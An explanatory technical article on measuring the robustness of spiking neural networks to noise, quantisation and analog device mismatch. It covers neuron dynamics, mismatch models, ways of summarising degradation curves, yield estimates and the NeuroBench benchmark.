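# Robustness of spiking neural networks to noise, low precision and device variation as a measure of reliability

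## How spiking networks compute, and what disturbs them on a chip

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons communicate only through spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses. In an ordinary neural network, each neuron turns its inputs into one number and passes it on. A spiking neuron adds up the spikes that reach it over time and sends out its own spike when the sum is high enough. When little happens at the sensor that feeds the network, few spikes flow, and a chip built for such a network uses little energy. Engineers call these chips neuromorphic, after the nervous tissue that inspired them, and intend them mostly for small devices that must stay switched on.

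The Dutch company Innatera sells one, a microcontroller named Pulsar. Devices built on it include a motor monitor from the consultancy 42T that classifies faults such as imbalance and misalignment from vibration, according to the company statement *Redefining the Cutting Edge* (Ramos, 2025). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026), Innatera disclosed on 19 October 2026 that Pulsar also runs a network of roughly 200 spiking neurons inside a robotic fingertip made by Analog Devices, where it distinguishes paper, plastic, foam and wood with 98% accuracy.

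A figure of that sort applies to the conditions of the test. In use, sensors are noisy, low-power arithmetic is imprecise, and manufacturing leaves no two analog circuits exactly alike. Researchers therefore compare clean accuracy, measured with no disturbance added, with accuracy under a disturbance of known strength. The less a network's accuracy falls as a disturbance grows, the more robust the network is to that disturbance. Following a single neuron through a few steps helps show why some disturbances matter much more than others.

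### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most research on spiking networks uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is one number, the membrane potential, which is a running sum of weighted input that leaks away over time. Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks*, write the change from one time step to the next as

U(t+1) = β · U(t) + I(t+1) − S(t) · Uth

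Here U is the membrane potential and β is the fraction of it that carries over from one step to the next. I(t+1) is the weighted input, the sum of the weights of all synapses (connections) on which a spike arrives at that step. Uth is the threshold. S(t) is 1 if the potential exceeded the threshold at step t, causing the neuron to spike, and 0 otherwise. The last term resets the neuron by subtracting the threshold from its potential after each output spike. Kolesnikov and colleagues set β to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.

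Take a neuron with these settings and two synapses, A with weight 0.7 and B with weight 0.5. The potential starts at zero. Spikes arrive on A at steps 1 and 4 and on B at steps 3 and 6.

| Step | Left after the leak | Reset | Weighted input | Membrane potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 0.7 (A) | 0.700 | |
| 2 | 0.630 | | | 0.630 | |
| 3 | 0.567 | | 0.5 (B) | 1.067 | spike |
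| 4 | 0.960 | −1 | 0.7 (A) | 0.660 | |
| 5 | 0.594 | | | 0.594 | |
| 6 | 0.535 | | 0.5 (B) | 1.035 | spike |

Neither weight is large enough to reach the threshold alone. The neuron fires because the spike on B arrives before the leak has removed too much of A's contribution. If the potential starts at zero, the neuron still fires when B's spike comes three steps after A's, but at four steps the sum is below the threshold.

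Published versions of this update differ in small ways that change the results. For instance, *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) subtracts the threshold in the same step as the spike, before the next leak. Under that rule, the potential in the example is 0.760 at step 4 and 1.116 at step 6. The potential at the second output spike therefore exceeds the threshold by 0.116, compared with 0.035 in the table. Both rules are called reset by subtraction, so anyone comparing two robustness tests should check which rule each test used.

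In a physical circuit the leak is continuous, and β depends on the circuit's time constant τ, the time the potential takes to fall to about 37% of its value without input. For a simulation step of length Δt, β equals e^(−Δt/τ), so a β of 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of about 9.5 steps. Time constants are among the quantities that vary between analog circuits, so β varies too.

### Spike codes and the class decision

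Spikes carry no magnitude, so a network has to express quantities through the number of spikes or their timing. In a rate code, the value is the number of spikes in a time window. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to encode an input such as a pixel's brightness, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At each time step, the encoder emits a spike with a probability equal to the value. A brightness of 0.8 then gives an average of 80 spikes in 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 4 spikes, or 5%. Over only 8 steps, the average is 6.4 spikes and the standard deviation is 1.1, or about 18%. The code is therefore noisy even before the hardware adds noise. Some networks avoid this by taking the same value as input at every step, as Kolesnikov and colleagues do for 200 steps per image.

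In a first-spike code, the value is how early a neuron's first spike arrives, and a stronger input gives an earlier spike. The code needs only one spike per neuron, which saves time and power. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), rate codes use more of both but tolerate errors better. Losing one spike out of 80 changes a rate-coded value by a little over 1%, whereas losing a neuron's only spike removes a first-spike value altogether.

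A spiking network that classifies inputs usually has one output neuron per class. With a rate code, the predicted class is the one whose neuron spikes most, which is how Kolesnikov and colleagues read handwritten digits from ten output neurons. With a first-spike code, it can be the one whose neuron fires first. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) used another readout in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*. They turned pixels into spike times and chose the output unit whose membrane potential peaked highest. Their chip reached its best accuracy within 8 microseconds of the first input spike.

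All of these readouts compare output neurons with one another, so only the ranking matters. Suppose the correct output neuron normally produces 60 spikes and a disturbance removes 10 of them. The answer stays right if the runner-up has 30 spikes but changes if it has 55. Many errors inside a network can therefore leave its accuracy unchanged, and the inputs it only narrowly classified correctly are the first to be misclassified.

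### Three kinds of hardware

Digital neuromorphic chips calculate the update above with binary arithmetic. Examples are Intel's research chip Loihi 2; SpiNNaker2, an array of small ARM processors from TU Dresden and the University of Manchester; and SynSense's Xylo, which targets low-power sensing. These chips use few bits for weights and potentials to save energy and memory. Every working copy of a given chip does the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so a network should behave identically on each copy.

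Mixed-signal chips have analog neurons or synapses and send spikes digitally. Cramer and colleagues say that these chips emulate neurons, while digital chips simulate them. On their chip, BrainScaleS-2 from Heidelberg University, the membrane potential is an actual voltage across a capacitor, and the leak is an actual current. The chip has 512 neuron circuits, each with a column of 256 synapses, and runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. Its synapses store weights as 6-bit numbers, so the chip has both low precision and analog variation. Innatera also describes the spiking part of its Pulsar chip as analog and digital.

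The other mixed-signal chip that appears often in this literature is DYNAP-SE, from the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. It has 1,024 analog neurons in four cores of 256, as *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports. The two chips differ in how precisely a user can calibrate them, which matters a good deal for robustness. On BrainScaleS-2, a user can set each neuron's parameters separately, and so can measure how far each circuit is off and adjust it to compensate. The neurons within a DYNAP-SE core share their leak and time-constant settings, according to *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), so correcting one neuron's time constant also shifts the other 255.

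Memristor arrays store weights as the conductances of memristors, which are resistors whose conductance changes under a strong voltage pulse and then keeps its new value. In a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing, input voltages on the rows produce a current on each column equal to the weighted sum of the inputs, so no processor has to fetch or multiply weights. *Mitigating Imperfections in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Circuits* (Fahimi, Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements on a 64 by 64 grid of titanium-oxide memristors. A single device could be tuned to within 1% of its target, but in the full grid each write also disturbs devices that share a wire with it. Conductances shifted with temperature, and some devices stuck at one value. The paper works out the consequences for non-spiking networks. An array that supplies the weighted input of spiking neurons has the same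 physical faults, although their effect on accuracy may well differ.

### Four disturbances

Tests of spiking networks mostly concern four disturbances, and each enters the neuron's update at a different place.

Noise from the sensor, or from the circuits that carry current into the neuron, changes the input I. Kolesnikov and colleagues distinguish additive noise, whose size does not depend on the signal, from multiplicative noise, which grows with the signal and nearly vanishes when the input is close to zero. They also apply both forms to the membrane potential and to the output spikes, since noise in analog hardware can arise at any of these stages.

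Disturbed spikes go missing, appear without cause or arrive at the wrong time, which changes the set of weights summed at a given step.

Storing weights or neuron states at low precision means rounding them to a small set of values, which is called quantisation. A 6-bit weight, for example, can take 64 values.

Device variation affects many properties of the neurons and synapses on a chip. *Real-time ultra-low power ECG anomaly detection using an event-driven neuromorphic processor* (2019) lists firing thresholds, synapse strengths and time constants as quantities that vary between the circuits of DYNAP-SE.

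The two-synapse neuron from above shows how little it can take. Each row below makes one change and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Potential when the last input spike arrives | Output spikes at step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.035 | 3 and 6 |
| Noise lowers the input at step 6 by 0.05 | 0.985 | 3 |
| The last input spike comes one step late | 0.981 | 3 |
| Rounding to multiples of 0.25 turns weight A into 0.75 | 1.105 | 3 and 6 |
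| Weight B is 10% too small | 0.948 | 3 |

Three of the four changes remove half of the neuron's output. The fourth, rounding, happens to push the potential further above the threshold and does no harm. This neuron is an extreme case, with two synapses and a margin of 0.035 on its second spike. In a larger network many such errors cancel. For a single neuron under noise, Kolesnikov and colleagues found roughly as many false spikes as lost ones, so the total count barely changed. This helps a rate code, which uses the spike count, but not a first-spike code, which uses the timing of one particular spike.

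### Trial noise and mismatch

The table hides a distinction on which most of the testing methods depend. The noise at step 6 is different at step 7 and different again on the next run. The 10% error in weight B is there at every step of every run, for as long as the chip exists. Random error that arises afresh at each time step or run is trial noise. Fixed differences between circuits of identical design, caused by manufacturing, are mismatch. (Rounding error is fixed as well, but it is the same on every copy of a chip, so a designer can see it in advance.)

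*Synaptic Delays for Temporal Feature Detection in Dynamic Neuromorphic Processors* (2019) notes that, because of mismatch on DYNAP-SE, a single parameter value set for a core produces a distribution of actual values across its neurons and synapses. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* (2021) measured the time constant of 256 synapses on one core and found 30 ± 4 milliseconds.

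The usual model of mismatch takes the value θ that the designer intended, which may be a weight, a threshold or a time constant, and replaces it with a random draw:

θ_chip ~ N(θ, (ζ|θ|)²)

The value on the chip comes from a normal distribution centred on θ with a standard deviation of ζ|θ|. The mismatch level ζ is the standard deviation of the error as a fraction of the parameter's size. The absolute value keeps the standard deviation positive for negative weights. For a weight of 0.5 and a ζ of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.05, so about two thirds of circuits fall between 0.45 and 0.55. If the 4 milliseconds measured on DYNAP-SE are a standard deviation, ζ for that time constant is about 0.13.

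A tester draws every parameter of the trained network once and keeps those values for the whole test, so each set of draws simulates a different chip. *Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability* (2025) models DYNAP-SE in much this way, with a multiplicative error for each simulated neuron.

The model is convenient but unrealistic in some ways. A weight of exactly zero never acquires an error, because its standard deviation is also zero, whereas a real circuit may leak a little current. At large ζ, the normal distribution also produces values with the wrong sign, about 2% of draws when ζ is 0.5. A wrong sign is unlikely for a weight on most hardware and meaningless for a time constant, so simulations at that level need a lower limit on the draw. Errors in different parameters are also usually modelled as independent.

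ζ also depends on how the chip is set. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) simulated mismatch in an analog neuron circuit that runs on extremely small currents. The firing frequency had a standard deviation of 36% of its mean, and a few neurons switched to a different firing pattern. With currents in the nanoampere range, the spread was far smaller but the circuit used more power. Users can therefore set the same design for accuracy or for low power, and a ζ measured at one setting is a poor guide to its value at the other.

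### What averaging removes

Trial noise and mismatch of equal size can have very different effects, because a neuron adds up its input over time. Suppose trial noise changes a neuron's input by 20% (one standard deviation) at each step, independently of other steps. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single error, so over 100 steps the error in the average input has a standard deviation of 20% / √100 = 2%.

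If mismatch makes one synapse 20% too strong, its contribution is 20% too large at every step. The average over 100 steps is therefore also 20% too large, and a longer run does not reduce the error.

Mismatch does, however, average out across synapses rather than time steps. If a neuron sums the input from 100 synapses of equal weight w, each with an independent error of standard deviation 20%, the intended sum is 100w. The errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.2w × √100 = 2w, or about 2% of the intended sum.

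Both results depend on conditions that real networks only partly meet. The 100 steps reduce noise only if something adds them all up, and a leaky neuron's membrane potential mostly reflects recent input. With β at 0.9, the potential averages over the equivalent of 19 independent steps, so 20% noise in the input leaves an error of roughly 4.6% in the potential (ignoring resets). Only counting output spikes over the whole window can reduce this error further. Noise that changes slowly averages out less. If each random error lasts for ten steps, 100 steps contain only ten independent errors, and averaging over them reduces 20% noise to 6.3%.

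How well averaging reduces the effect of mismatch depends most on the signs of the weights. If 60 synapses of weight +1 and 40 of weight −1 are all active, the intended sum is 20. The errors still add up to a standard deviation of 2, whatever the signs of the weights, and that is now 10% of the sum. Trained networks contain many positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so the 2% figure is closer to a best case. A few dominant weights among many tiny ones also weaken the averaging.

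Errors must also be independent to cancel out in the sum. If all 100 synapses are 20% too strong for a shared reason, the sum is 20% too large. Temperature can cause shared errors because it affects a whole array at once. Fahimi and colleagues found that, in most neurons, warming shifted the summed input steadily in one direction. Shared errors can still do less harm than independent ones. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that their network tolerated noise better when it was identical in all hidden neurons at each step than when it differed from neuron to neuron. This is probably because the positive and negative weights of the next layer cancel much of an error that all hidden neurons share, and an error common to all output neurons does not change their ranking.

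Users of mixed-signal chips deliberately average over several neurons to reduce error. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* uses ten DYNAP-SE neurons for each unit of the network, which should cut a 20% error to about 6% if the errors are independent. This reduces both trial noise and mismatch without a longer run, but a chip of 1,024 neurons then holds only 102 units.

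Trial noise and mismatch have to be tested differently. Suppose a network runs a thousand times on a single chip and reaches nearly the same accuracy every time. The small spread shows that trial noise does little harm. It gives no information about mismatch, because the same fixed errors were present in every run and may happen to be harmless. To measure the effect of mismatch, the tester has to run the network on a different chip, either another physical copy or a newly drawn simulated one.

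## Turning accuracy under disturbance into a reliability figure

Each run of a network on a simulated chip gives one accuracy value. To support a claim that a network is robust, researchers usually collect hundreds of these values at several disturbance strengths, then summarize them in a few numbers reported beside clean accuracy. The choice of summary can change which of two networks looks better.

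### Making a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots accuracy against the strength of one disturbance. The tester picks the disturbance, a scale for its strength (such as the mismatch level ζ or the percentage of spikes deleted), and a list of strengths that starts at zero. At each strength, the tester draws the disturbance at random many times, runs the whole test set on each draw, and plots the average accuracy and its spread.

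Olin-Ammentorp, Beckmann and colleagues (2019), in *Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The score was the number of simulated cycles before the pole fell, up to 15,000 cycles, or five simulated minutes. The researchers shifted the weights of every neuron by a fixed distance in a random direction and scored the network again. They took the median score over ten random directions, then repeated the test at a larger distance. They tested neurons with and without a leak, and with and without random firing. Networks that fire at random score differently on every run, so each of their ten scores was itself the median of 20 runs.

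Repeated runs account for trial noise, and repeated sampling of weight errors accounts for mismatch, but neither shows whether the training run was a lucky one. A tester therefore also needs several networks trained from different random starting points. Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues used 12 to 34 networks for each type of neuron, but many published curves are based on far fewer.

The range of disturbance strengths should include the strength measured on the target hardware and extend some way beyond it. If the range stops too early, every network looks robust. If it extends far beyond what a chip would produce, the results at the far end can dominate any summary of the whole curve.

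### Summaries of the whole curve

*Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization* (Büchel, Faber and Muir, 2021) contains enough data to try out the usual summaries. Büchel and colleagues trained a recurrent spiking network to sort electrocardiogram recordings into four classes, both in the ordinary way and with a robust method that adds random noise to the weights and penalises outputs that change when the weights do. They then simulated mismatch in the weights, with 100 random draws across two trained copies of the network at each level.

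| Mismatch level ζ | Ordinary: mean accuracy | Ordinary: worst | Robust: mean accuracy | Robust: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.07% | 99.03% | 99.07% | 98.73% |
| 0.1 | 98.95% | 97.76% | 99.04% | 98.36% |
| 0.2 | 97.22% | 91.87% | 98.87% | 96.94% |
| 0.3 | 92.97% | 65.30% | 98.45% | 96.49% |
| 0.5 | 76.55% | 35.75% | 94.86% | 82.39% |
| 0.7 | 58.67% | 29.48% | 82.02% | 50.22% |

Anyone choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have to toss a coin.

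The simplest summary is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy at one stated disturbance strength. At ζ = 0.3 the drop is 6.10 percentage points for ordinary training and 0.62 points for robust training. The share of accuracy kept, which is accuracy at that strength divided by clean accuracy, is 93.8% and 99.4% respectively. Both measures depend on the strength chosen. At ζ = 0.1 the drops are 0.12 and 0.03 points, a difference few people would care about.

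The drop in accuracy and the share of accuracy kept also both leave out the starting accuracy. In a 2025 workshop paper on conventional networks, *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues report an image classifier that scored only 10% without noise when they rounded its internal signals too coarsely. Guessing among ten classes gives the same score, so noise cannot push it any lower. The classifier's drop would therefore be zero and its share kept 100%.

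The share of accuracy kept also makes serious damage look mild when clean accuracy is high. The ordinary heartbeat network kept 93.8% of its accuracy, but its error rate rose from 0.93% to 7.03%, so it misread more than seven times as many heartbeats. The robust network's error rate rose from 0.93% to 1.55%. For networks with high clean accuracy, comparing error rates is less misleading.

The area under the accuracy curve uses every disturbance strength instead of one. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average accuracy over that range. If straight lines join the points in the table, the average from ζ = 0 to 0.7 is 85.3% for ordinary training and 95.3% for robust training. From 0 to 0.3, the averages are 97.4% and 98.9%. The gap between the two methods is therefore 10 points or 1.5 points, depending on where the range ends.

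The range of ζ used for averaging can even reverse a ranking. Büchel and colleagues also trained the heartbeat network with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The dropout network had slightly lower clean accuracy (98.10%), but it degraded more slowly and overtook the ordinarily trained network between ζ = 0.2 and 0.3. Ordinary training has the higher average accuracy up to ζ = 0.3 (97.4% against 97.0%), but dropout has the higher average up to 0.7 (90.8% against 85.3%). For a chip with a ζ of 0.1, ordinary training is still the better choice.

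### The strength at which a network is half broken

Another approach turns the question around and reports how strong the disturbance has to be before performance falls to some halfway point. Wang and colleagues use the midpoint noise level, which they take from earlier work by Borras, Klein and Fröning. They fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the measured accuracies:

F(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

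Here σ is the strength of the noise, a_max and a_min are the highest and lowest accuracies, and s sets how gradual the fall is. The midpoint noise level is μ. When σ equals μ, the exponential is 1 and the accuracy is exactly halfway between a_max and a_min. For a ten-class task with a best accuracy of 75% and a guessing level of 10%, that is 42.5%. (The paper also describes the midpoint in words as half the maximum accuracy, which would be 37.5%, so a reader comparing two studies should check the formula.)

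The fit uses all the points, gives less weight to uncertain ones, and returns an error estimate for μ. Wang and colleagues ran ten networks with different starting weights for each point on the curves of their smallest network.

The midpoint has to be read alongside peak accuracy because it doesn't show how well a network performs with little disturbance, the conditions in which people would actually use it. For the image classifier VGG-11, Wang and colleagues found that training with 8-bit numbers and a coarse rounding step raised the midpoint from 0.154 at full numerical precision to 0.222, a 44% gain in robustness by this measure. But peak accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.8%, so the network makes nearly twice as many mistakes when there is little disturbance. The trade-off was much better for another classifier, ResNet-18, where one 4-bit version raised the midpoint from 0.495 to 0.665 and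 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

On the heartbeat data, the midpoint has a different problem. If guessing gives about 25% on four classes, the midpoint is an accuracy of about 62%. A network with ordinary training falls to that accuracy at a ζ of about 0.66, and one with robust training stays above it throughout the tested range. The time constants measured on DYNAP-SE had a ζ of about 0.13. A heartbeat monitor with 62% accuracy is useless, so a buyer has little reason to care exactly how much mismatch would reduce its accuracy to that level.

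Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues used a similar measure for the pole-balancing task. For each network, they found the size of weight error that cut the median score to 7,500 cycles, which is 50% of the maximum possible. This threshold is the same for every network, whereas the midpoint depends on each network's own best accuracy. A fixed threshold works well when the worst possible score is near zero, but this one would fail for a classifier with two equally common classes, because guessing already scores 50%.

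By this measure, neurons that fire partly at random tolerated significantly larger weight errors than neurons that do not, and a leak made no significant difference. In the curves, networks with random firing kept a high score up to weight errors of about 20%, while the others started to fail at about 2%. These percentages are the combined distance moved by all of a neuron's weights, not values of ζ, so a distance of 0.2 spread evenly over 100 synapses changes each weight by only 0.02.

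The comparison also leaves out the many failed attempts to produce the robust networks. With roughly the same computing effort, the optimiser produced 34 networks with neither leak nor random firing, but only 14 with random firing alone and 12 with both. The robust networks also had a lower threshold to meet. The researchers accepted a randomly firing network if its median score exceeded 12,000 cycles, whereas every network without random firing reached the full 15,000.

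Here are the summaries side by side for the heartbeat network.

| Summary | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.07% | 99.07% |
| Accuracy drop at ζ = 0.3 | 6.10 points | 0.62 points |
| Share of accuracy kept at ζ = 0.3 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| Average accuracy, ζ from 0 to 0.3 | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Average accuracy, ζ from 0 to 0.7 | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| Midpoint, as a mismatch level | about 0.66 | above 0.7 |
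| Worst simulated chip at ζ = 0.3 | 65.30% | 96.49% |

### From the average chip to the bad one

Every row except the last gives an average over chips, whereas each user depends on a single chip. At ζ = 0.3, the ordinary heartbeat network has a mean accuracy of 92.97%, but one of its simulated chips scored 65.30%. A patient monitor with that chip would get about one in three readings wrong. The robust network's worst chip scored 96.49%, higher than the ordinary network's mean.

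The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, gives little indication here of how inaccurate the worst chip is. For ordinary training at ζ = 0.3 it is 4.38 points, so the worst chip lies more than six standard deviations below the mean. If the accuracies were normally distributed, a chip that bad would almost never appear among 100. Accuracy under mismatch has a ceiling just above the mean and a long tail below it, so the mean and standard deviation describe it poorly.

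The published spread also combines differences from training with differences from mismatch. The two robust networks differ even without mismatch, since a mean of 99.07%, a standard deviation of 0.34 and a minimum of 98.73% imply that one scored 98.73% and the other 99.41%. Some of the spread at higher ζ therefore comes from training, and a chip maker can avoid it by picking the better network.

The minimum has the opposite fault to the mean, because it depends on a single simulated chip. A minimum over 1,000 chips is usually lower than a minimum over 100 of the same kind, so minima from studies of different sizes are not comparable. A tester can also usually get a better minimum by simulating fewer chips.

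Yield, the share of chips that reach a required accuracy, is a more stable figure and the closest to what a manufacturer needs. Büchel and colleagues do not report it, and their table does not give enough information to calculate it for ordinary training. Suppose the monitor needs 90% accuracy at ζ = 0.3. With 100 simulated chips, the published mean, standard deviation and minimum are compatible with any yield from about 48% to 99%. With robust training, the worst chip scored 96.49%, so all the simulated chips reach 90%, but the yield at a requirement of 98% is again unknown.

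Some chips may still fail in use even if every chip in such a test passes. If a fraction p of all chips fails, the chance that 100 independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is 2.95%. So after 100 draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of chips fail. For n draws the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that fewer than one chip in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. The bound is weaker when the draws are spread over several trained networks but only one of them goes into the product. If Büchel and colleagues split their 100 draws evenly between two networks, the bound for each network is about 6%.

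When some chips do fail, the tester wants to know how precise the measured yield is. Göğebakan, Magliano and colleagues (2024), in *SpikingJET*, use a standard sampling formula to decide how many hardware faults to inject into a spiking network, and it works for simulated chips as well. When the possible cases are practically unlimited, it reduces to

n = t² · p(1 − p) / e²

where e is the margin of error and t is the number of standard deviations that matches the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%). Setting p to 0.5 is the cautious choice, since it gives the largest n. A margin of one point at 99% confidence takes about 16,600 draws, and SpikingJET injected between 15,944 and 16,578 faults in each of its three test networks. With 100 draws the margin at 95% confidence is almost ten points. In software, 16,600 simulated chips may be affordable for a small network. With physical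 chips they never are.

Göğebakan and colleagues also record how often the disturbed network's top answer differs from the undisturbed network's. If a disturbance turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed. Those changes are faults in a device whose users expect the same input to give the same output.

### Why robustness gets a place beside accuracy

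Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*, define a reliability failure as a device's inability to function properly throughout its intended lifetime. Clean accuracy has little to do with this definition because it describes one ideal network on one set of inputs at one moment. A robustness test at least shows whether the network still functions when conditions depart from the ideal, as they always do on an analog chip.

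The heartbeat result is the strongest practical argument for reporting a reliability figure. Two networks of the same size, with the same clean accuracy on the same task, differed by more than 30 points in accuracy on their worst chips, and simulation revealed the difference before any chips were made.

There is also a plausible reason why robustness to one disturbance would extend to others. Büchel and colleagues found that the membrane potentials in a robustly trained network spent less time close to the firing threshold. A neuron that stays well away from its threshold should neither gain nor lose a spike because of a slightly wrong weight, a little input noise or a small shift in the threshold. If so, a test with simulated mismatch would also give some evidence about disturbances that nobody had simulated.

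The evidence for that last step is thin. In the same study, training networks against deliberately harmful changes to the inputs generally did little to improve their tolerance to weight errors, though a speech task was an exception. Robustness seems to depend on both the network and the disturbance, so a reliability figure means very little without the disturbance it was measured under.

### Where the argument is weak

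The tester chooses the disturbance, and some choices make the test easy to pass. One is noise of a fixed size added to the membrane potential. In the neuron equation from the previous section, multiplying every weight and the threshold by ten also multiplies the potential by ten, so the neuron spikes at the same steps. The fixed noise is now ten times smaller relative to the threshold, and the network appears more robust even though it computes the same thing. The supply voltage would limit this scaling on a real chip, but not in a simulation.

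Büchel and colleagues showed the same effect for weights. They trained two small conventional networks on images, let the weights of one grow to a magnitude of 2.0 and held those of the other at 0.2, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both. The network with large weights became steadily more robust during training, while the other's robustness stayed poor, although the two performed similarly without noise. This is one reason to use mismatch that scales with each parameter's size, as ζ does. The other is that real hardware behaves similarly. When they measured several weights and time constants on a mixed-signal chip with an oscilloscope, the standard deviation of the measured values grew in proportion to the intended value.

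The damage from weight errors depends heavily on their direction as well as their size. A conventional network classifying pictures of clothing scored 91.40%. Random weight errors at ζ = 0.1 reduced this to 90.63%, while errors within the same limit, chosen by an algorithm to do the most damage, reduced it to 17.50%. Manufacturing errors aren't chosen to do damage, so the random figure is the relevant one for mismatch. But the gap shows that some very bad combinations of errors exist within ordinary tolerances, and a few hundred random draws are very unlikely to find them.

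Testers also usually disturb only some of the properties that vary. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the weights in the heartbeat test, not the thresholds or time constants. The simulated weights had full numerical precision, which some of the target chips cannot store. Spyrou and colleagues distinguish variation within a chip from variation between whole chips, and independent random draws miss the second kind because they never produce a chip on which every threshold is 10% too high.

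Time is the largest omission, given that the definition of reliability speaks of a lifetime. Spyrou and colleagues separate failures present when the chip leaves the factory from those that develop in operation, through wear or from outside causes. A mismatch test covers only the factory kind. Büchel and colleagues did go further in one experiment, with a simulated array of phase-change memory, whose devices store a weight as a conductance that decays:

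G(t) = G₀ · (t / t₀)^(−ν)

G₀ is the conductance programmed at time t₀ and ν is the drift coefficient. With a ν of 0.05, a device loses about 11% of its conductance every time its age grows tenfold. Scaling up the chip's output would correct this if all devices drifted alike, but ν varies from device to device, so some error remains and grows with age. The simulation covered up to a year of drift in a conventional image classifier. The heartbeat network was not tested this way, so its 96.49% figure applies to a chip on its first day.

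The heartbeat comparison is good evidence that one way of training tolerates weight mismatch better than another, on that task and for chips that behave like the model. It does not show how reliable a heartbeat monitor would be, because it sets no required accuracy, has no measured ζ for the actual chip, and leaves out the other parameters and changes over time. A chip with a ζ of 0.1 would hardly benefit from the robust training, since the worst simulated chips at that level scored 97.76% and 98.36% under the two training methods.

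### What the field's benchmark suite scores

If robustness had an agreed place beside accuracy, it would most naturally be in NeuroBench, a benchmark suite for neuromorphic computing built by about a hundred researchers from universities and companies, including Innatera, SynSense and Intel. Dylan Muir, one of the three researchers behind the heartbeat study, is among them. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks, one for algorithms in simulation and one for complete systems on hardware.

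The algorithm track scores how correct a network's answers are and what resources it uses, measured by memory footprint, the share of weights that are zero, the share of neurons that stay silent, and the number of synaptic operations. Footprint depends on the number of bits per weight, so a low-precision network scores better on memory, and any loss from rounding shows up in its accuracy score. The track has no score for noise or mismatch, and its first version assumes digital execution in time steps, where mismatch does not occur.

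In the 2023 preprint of *NeuroBench*, Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues deliberately omit a metric for noise robustness. They call it important for algorithms meant for analog hardware, but class it as specific to one type of solution and leave such metrics for the community to contribute in later releases. They do use the word robustness for one baseline experiment, which tested forecasting networks on time series of varying difficulty. But they trained the networks afresh on each series, so the experiment tests how well one set of design choices suits several problems.

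Later releases of NeuroBench have not filled the gap. Version 2.3.0 includes an example that recognises spoken commands with a spiking network and prints the footprint, the two sparsity measures, the accuracy (85.6%) and the synaptic operations. In mid-2026, the documentation listed seven benchmarks, none of which tests robustness.

The system track comes closer to measuring reliability, though it wasn't designed to. It scores correctness, timing and efficiency on real hardware, so a mixed-signal chip's accuracy would already include any loss from mismatch between its devices. But the track doesn't measure how accuracy varies between copies of the chip, so a manufacturer could submit its best one.

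Researchers can still use NeuroBench for robustness tests, because the software accepts any wrapped network and any added metric. A tester can wrap 100 disturbed versions of a network and collect their accuracies. But the tester chooses the disturbance, its strengths and how to summarize the accuracies, so two papers that both use NeuroBench may report robustness figures that are not comparable.

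## Testing with noisy inputs

Input noise is the easiest disturbance to test because the tester only has to alter the test data. The tester must still choose the type and strength of the noise, whether to add it before or after encoding the input as spikes, and whether to include it in training. A poor choice on any of these can make a fragile network look robust.

### Noise that resembles the sensor's

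Tests on images usually add Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. This imitates a camera's electronic noise fairly well, but fog, blur and compression also degrade images. Two standard sets of corrupted images, CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, cover these conditions. They contain altered copies of the test images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), with 19 types of corruption at five severities.

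The type of corruption can determine which network performs better. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) compared a first-spike code with a rate code on corrupted images. The first-spike network made fewer errors on most types of corruption, including fog, snow, zoom blur and JPEG compression. It made more errors at several severities of Gaussian noise and shot noise (random variation in the number of photons that reach a pixel). A test with Gaussian noise alone would have favoured the rate-coded network, although the first-spike network would probably suit an outdoor camera better.

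Tests on event-camera inputs need a different kind of noise. Each pixel reports a change in brightness as an event, so the output already resembles spikes, and noise can appear as spurious events. *Event Camera Meets Mobile Embodied Perception* (2025) traces these to fluctuating light and leakage currents, which trigger scattered events known as background activity, and to pixels that fail to reset ("hot pixels"), which fire continuously. The amount of background activity depends on the camera's bias settings, according to *Learning from Noise* (2025), so a tester should measure it at the settings the product will use.

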